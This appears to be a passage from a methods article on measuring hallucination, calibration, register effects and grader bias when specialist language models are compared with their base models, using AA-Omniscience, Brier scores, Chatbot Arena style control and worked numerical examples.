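Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set λ to 1. Their benchmark, from Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including health and law. The model has no search tool, and the prompt tells it that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A grading model sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), which give two scores:

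$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The invented base model would score 40 on the index and the specialist 34. With the milder half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version, both would score 50.

Real models differ in the same way. In the original results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon as the one with the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

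Raw counts are safer than the hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. If the hypothetical base model learned the answers to 50 questions it used to decline and made no new mistakes, its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 57%.

Wording can also change a reply's category. One example in the grader's instructions is a reply that includes an admission of not knowing who proposed a thought experiment, then suggests it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. A model that merely stopped hedging would therefore seem to attempt more questions, which is another reason to run the version without abstention.

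In AA-Omniscience, models are told to give only the answer, so it doesn't measure register. Artificial Analysis compares models from different companies rather than specialists with their base models, but a developer could run an open specialist and its base on the public questions. Scores on the public and private questions correlate closely (r = 0.991 across 86 models). However, Jackson and colleagues warn that the original public set, which had a tenth of the questions, was too small to give reliable results for a single field.

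### Questions with no answer in the source

The test should include some questions that the supplied material does not answer, as in Li and Liu's test of numerical discipline. But if every question were of this kind, a model that always refused would get a perfect score, as it would on RealFin.

Evaluators can use each document twice. For example, they could take 100 discharge letters that state a dose and make a copy of each with the dose deleted. A good model reports the dose from the complete letters and indicates that it is missing from the edited ones. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) similarly combines answerable and unanswerable questions in Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions, though free text would be a harder test.

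### Scoring stated confidence

To measure calibration, evaluators can ask each model for the probability that its answer is right and calculate the Brier score, the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that always assigns 50% scores 0.25.

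Suppose the base model states 75% for each of its 800 answers, which is exactly how often it is right. It scores 0.188. The specialist states 95% for each of its 980:

$$B = \frac{660\,(0.95-1)^2 + 320\,(0.95-0)^2}{980} \approx 0.296$$

That score is worse than it would have been with 50% confidence on every answer. If the specialist had stated 67% confidence each time, matching how often it was right, it would have scored 0.220. So 0.032 of the gap between the models comes from the specialist being right less often, and 0.076 comes from its overconfidence.

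Unlike the expected calibration error, the Brier score also improves when a model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the base model had given 500 answers with 95% confidence, of which 475 were right, and the other 300 with 42% confidence, of which 125 were right. Its calibration error would still be about zero, but its Brier score would fall to 0.121, and users would know to check the 42% answers. The AUC measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence, its AUC on school mathematics rose from 0.53 to 0.76.

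If evaluators score only attempted answers, a model that attempts only the easy questions will look more accurate than it is, so they should also collect a best guess and a probability for all 1,000 questions. To score how confident the prose sounds as well, they can remove the stated probability, ask readers to estimate the chance that the answer is right, and calculate the Brier score of those estimates.

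### The same claims in two registers

The two models' answers differ in both content and style, so comparing them directly can't separate the effects of content and style. Evaluators can instead have a third model rewrite every answer twice, once in plain words and once in expert register, which gives four sets of answers. Even answers that are already plain should get the plain rewrite, so that all four sets carry the same traces of rewriting.

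When a model rewrites answers in a different register, wrong answers have to stay wrong, but a capable model may quietly correct one or add a warning. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses prompts that turn medical answers into textbook, patient, clinical-note or colloquial language and include an example of a wrong answer that stays wrong. A judging model then rejects any rewrite that changes the answer or softens it, for example by telling the reader to check with a doctor.

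Confidence is the hardest part of register to vary without changing the content. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of research papers, has strict rules for preserving content. But in one of its examples, the original sentence says that papers with different styles "also differ" in content and quality, while the high-confidence version says that they "invariably differ". The second claim is stronger, because one counterexample would make it false. It would be better to keep every hedge and qualifier in both registers and vary expressions of confidence as a separate factor.

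Someone then has to check that the claims are the same. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses two models to check whether rewritten questions keep the necessary information, and bases its error bars on the cases where the models disagree. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), human annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed the meaning of a claim but disagreed about which claims it had changed. Evaluators could report the results with and without the disputed answers.

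### Checking answers claim by claim

Experts who rate a whole answer may give it credit for fluent prose. In claim-by-claim checking, they see only individual statements from the answer, in random order and without the model's name, and check each against a reliable source.

The invented methotrexate answer from the beginning contains about six claims: the dose, the route, the frequency, the folic acid and two kinds of monitoring. Five of the six (83%) are correct, but the other is dangerous. Experts should therefore record the number of false claims and how much harm each could do, as well as the percentage of claims that are correct. They also need a list of essential points, because checking the claims in an answer can't reveal what it omits. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes MLCR-AA, a test on long medical records that covers both problems by passing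 an answer only if it is complete and makes no claim that contradicts the record.

Blinding the experts isn't enough if they only give preferences. Kocaman (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, reports that doctors preferred a small medical model from the company John Snow Labs to GPT-4o 45% to 92% more often on factuality, relevance and conciseness. The doctors didn't know which model had written which answer, and neither model could have seen the 500 new test cases in training. But John Snow Labs ran the study itself, and the medical model isn't a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. The factuality preferences also don't measure how many false claims either model made.

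### From wrong answers to accepted ones

The last step is to show each user one randomly chosen version of an answer and let them accept or reject it. Suppose users accept 70% of wrong answers in plain register and 85% in expert register, whichever model they came from. These are the wrong answers they accept:

| | Plain register | Expert register |
|---|---|---|
| Base (200 wrong) | 140 | 170 |
| Specialist (320 wrong) | 224 | 272 |

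If the base writes plainly and the specialist writes like an expert, accepted errors rise from 140 to 272. Of the extra 132, 84 come from the additional errors and 48 from the register:

$$(320-200)\times 0.70 = 84, \qquad 320\times(0.85-0.70) = 48$$

This split depends on which change is counted first. If register is counted first, it accounts for only 30 accepted errors (from 140 to 170), and the additional errors account for 102. The two calculations differ by 18 because the additional errors are also more persuasive, and those 18 accepted errors need both causes. Averaging the two orders gives 93 for the additional errors and 39 for register, but publishing all four cells is more informative.

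Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. If users accept 80% of right answers in plain register and 90% in expert register, the number of right answers they accept rises from 480 to 594. With the specialist, they then accept 114 more right answers and 132 more wrong ones. That would be a bad trade for most medical questions, but it might be fine for brainstorming legal arguments.

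The example assumes that both models' mistakes are equally believable in the same register. A real specialist model's mistakes may be more believable, so the experiment should measure acceptance separately in all four cells. About 120 independent judgments per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between acceptance rates of 70% and 85%, but more would be needed if each person judges several answers. Some users should also see the models' original answers, because fine-tuning can make a model terse, and the effect of expert register would then be poor evidence of how that model affects users.

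### Style-controlled rankings

Public rankings based on people's preferences offer a cheaper approach, which is to adjust for style afterwards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the regression that turns these votes into a ranking:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\cdot z\big)$$

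Each β is a model's strength. The vector z lists the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and bulleted lists, and γ is how much each difference affects the vote. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published this method in August. Under it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had the largest effect of the style features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which covers a later version that includes emoji and emotional tone, gives length a coefficient of 0.24 and headers 0.03. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that answers with a neutral tone lost to those with every other tone except "negative", which puts a model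 that states medical facts plainly at a disadvantage.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is only observational. Longer answers may win votes because they explain more, so adjusting for length can remove credit for real quality as well as for padding. The controls also leave out technical vocabulary and confident tone, the parts of register that matter most here, although these could be added to the same regression. A correction that works for one kind of question may not work for another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of search-based answers by default, because style had different effects there. Even with a perfect correction, the ranking would still measure which answers people prefer rather than which are accurate.

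### Can a model do the grading?

Expert time is expensive, so most large studies use a model to grade answers. If the grader misses more errors when the prose sounds expert, it will bias the comparison between the base model and the specialist. Suppose the base model makes 200 errors and the specialist makes 320, and the grader misses 5% of the base model's plain mistakes and 20% of the specialist's expert-sounding ones. It would then count 190 errors against 256, and the measured gap would shrink from 120 to 66.

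Evaluators can test a grader for this before they rely on it. They can give it the same claim in both registers and check whether its verdict changes, then give it right and wrong answers in one register and check whether it tells them apart. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) uses pairs of the second kind, identical except for the answer itself. Asking about facts and tone separately also helps. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the judge is given the correct reading of a dataset and has one flag for a changed conclusion and another for a change in tone alone.

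Removing style differences doesn't make a weak grader reliable. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 mathematics answers by real students that a model had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format. After the rewrite, 88.9% were still badly misgraded. Kocaman also points out that using a model to judge medical answers is circular, because the model's own medical knowledge needs to be checked.

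An answer key avoids much of this problem. For AA-Omniscience, the grader only has to match a short reply to a known answer. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human grading more closely than three other models did, though they don't give the rate of agreement. For longer work, Artificial Analysis often uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which reduces the effect of a judge favoring answers from its own model family. The models on a panel may still all score polished prose higher, so experts should regrade a random sample from each of the four sets to estimate the grading error rate in each register.

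### What earlier studies measured and left out

| Case | Compared with its own base? | Measured | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten medical models (Jeong and colleagues) | Yes | Accuracy on questions with fixed answers | Abstention, free text, users |
| KMed | Yes | Exam accuracy, rubric scores | Rate of false claims, users |
| Med-PaLM 2 | No | Physicians' and lay people's ratings | Base model, claim-by-claim checks |
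| OpenEvidence and UpToDate | No | Physicians' ratings and preferences | Training methods, claim-by-claim checks |
| Baichuan-M3 | Only with and without the penalty | Refuted and uncertain claims | Underlying general model, users |
| SaulLM-7B (El Hamdani and colleagues) | Yes | Right answers and abstentions | Long answers, register, users |
| Chinese statute models (Hu and colleagues) | Yes | Exact statutes, truthfulness of advice | Abstention, users |
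| Harvey's case law model | Yes | Lawyers' preferences | A defined error rate, control for length |
| Harvey's GLM-5.1 | Yes | Rubric criteria met | Total number of invented claims |
| Financial summaries (Li and Liu) | Yes | Invented figures | Users |
| Fin-R1 | Yes | Accuracy on financial questions | Summaries with missing figures, users |
| ChatGPT imitators (Gudibande and colleagues) | Yes, on factual tests | Accuracy, crowd workers' ratings | Whether people relied on the answers |
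| Confidence training (Steyvers and colleagues) | Yes | Accuracy, calibration | Confidence of the prose, users |
| Expressions of doubt (Kim and colleagues) | No | Users' answers after right and wrong advice | Fine-tuned models, expert register |

Li and Liu's summaries would suit the missing test with users, because they come from matched models and a reader can quickly check their figures against the source text. Researchers could rewrite the base model's summaries in an analyst's style and the fine-tuned models' summaries in plain words, then ask finance professionals which figures they would use.
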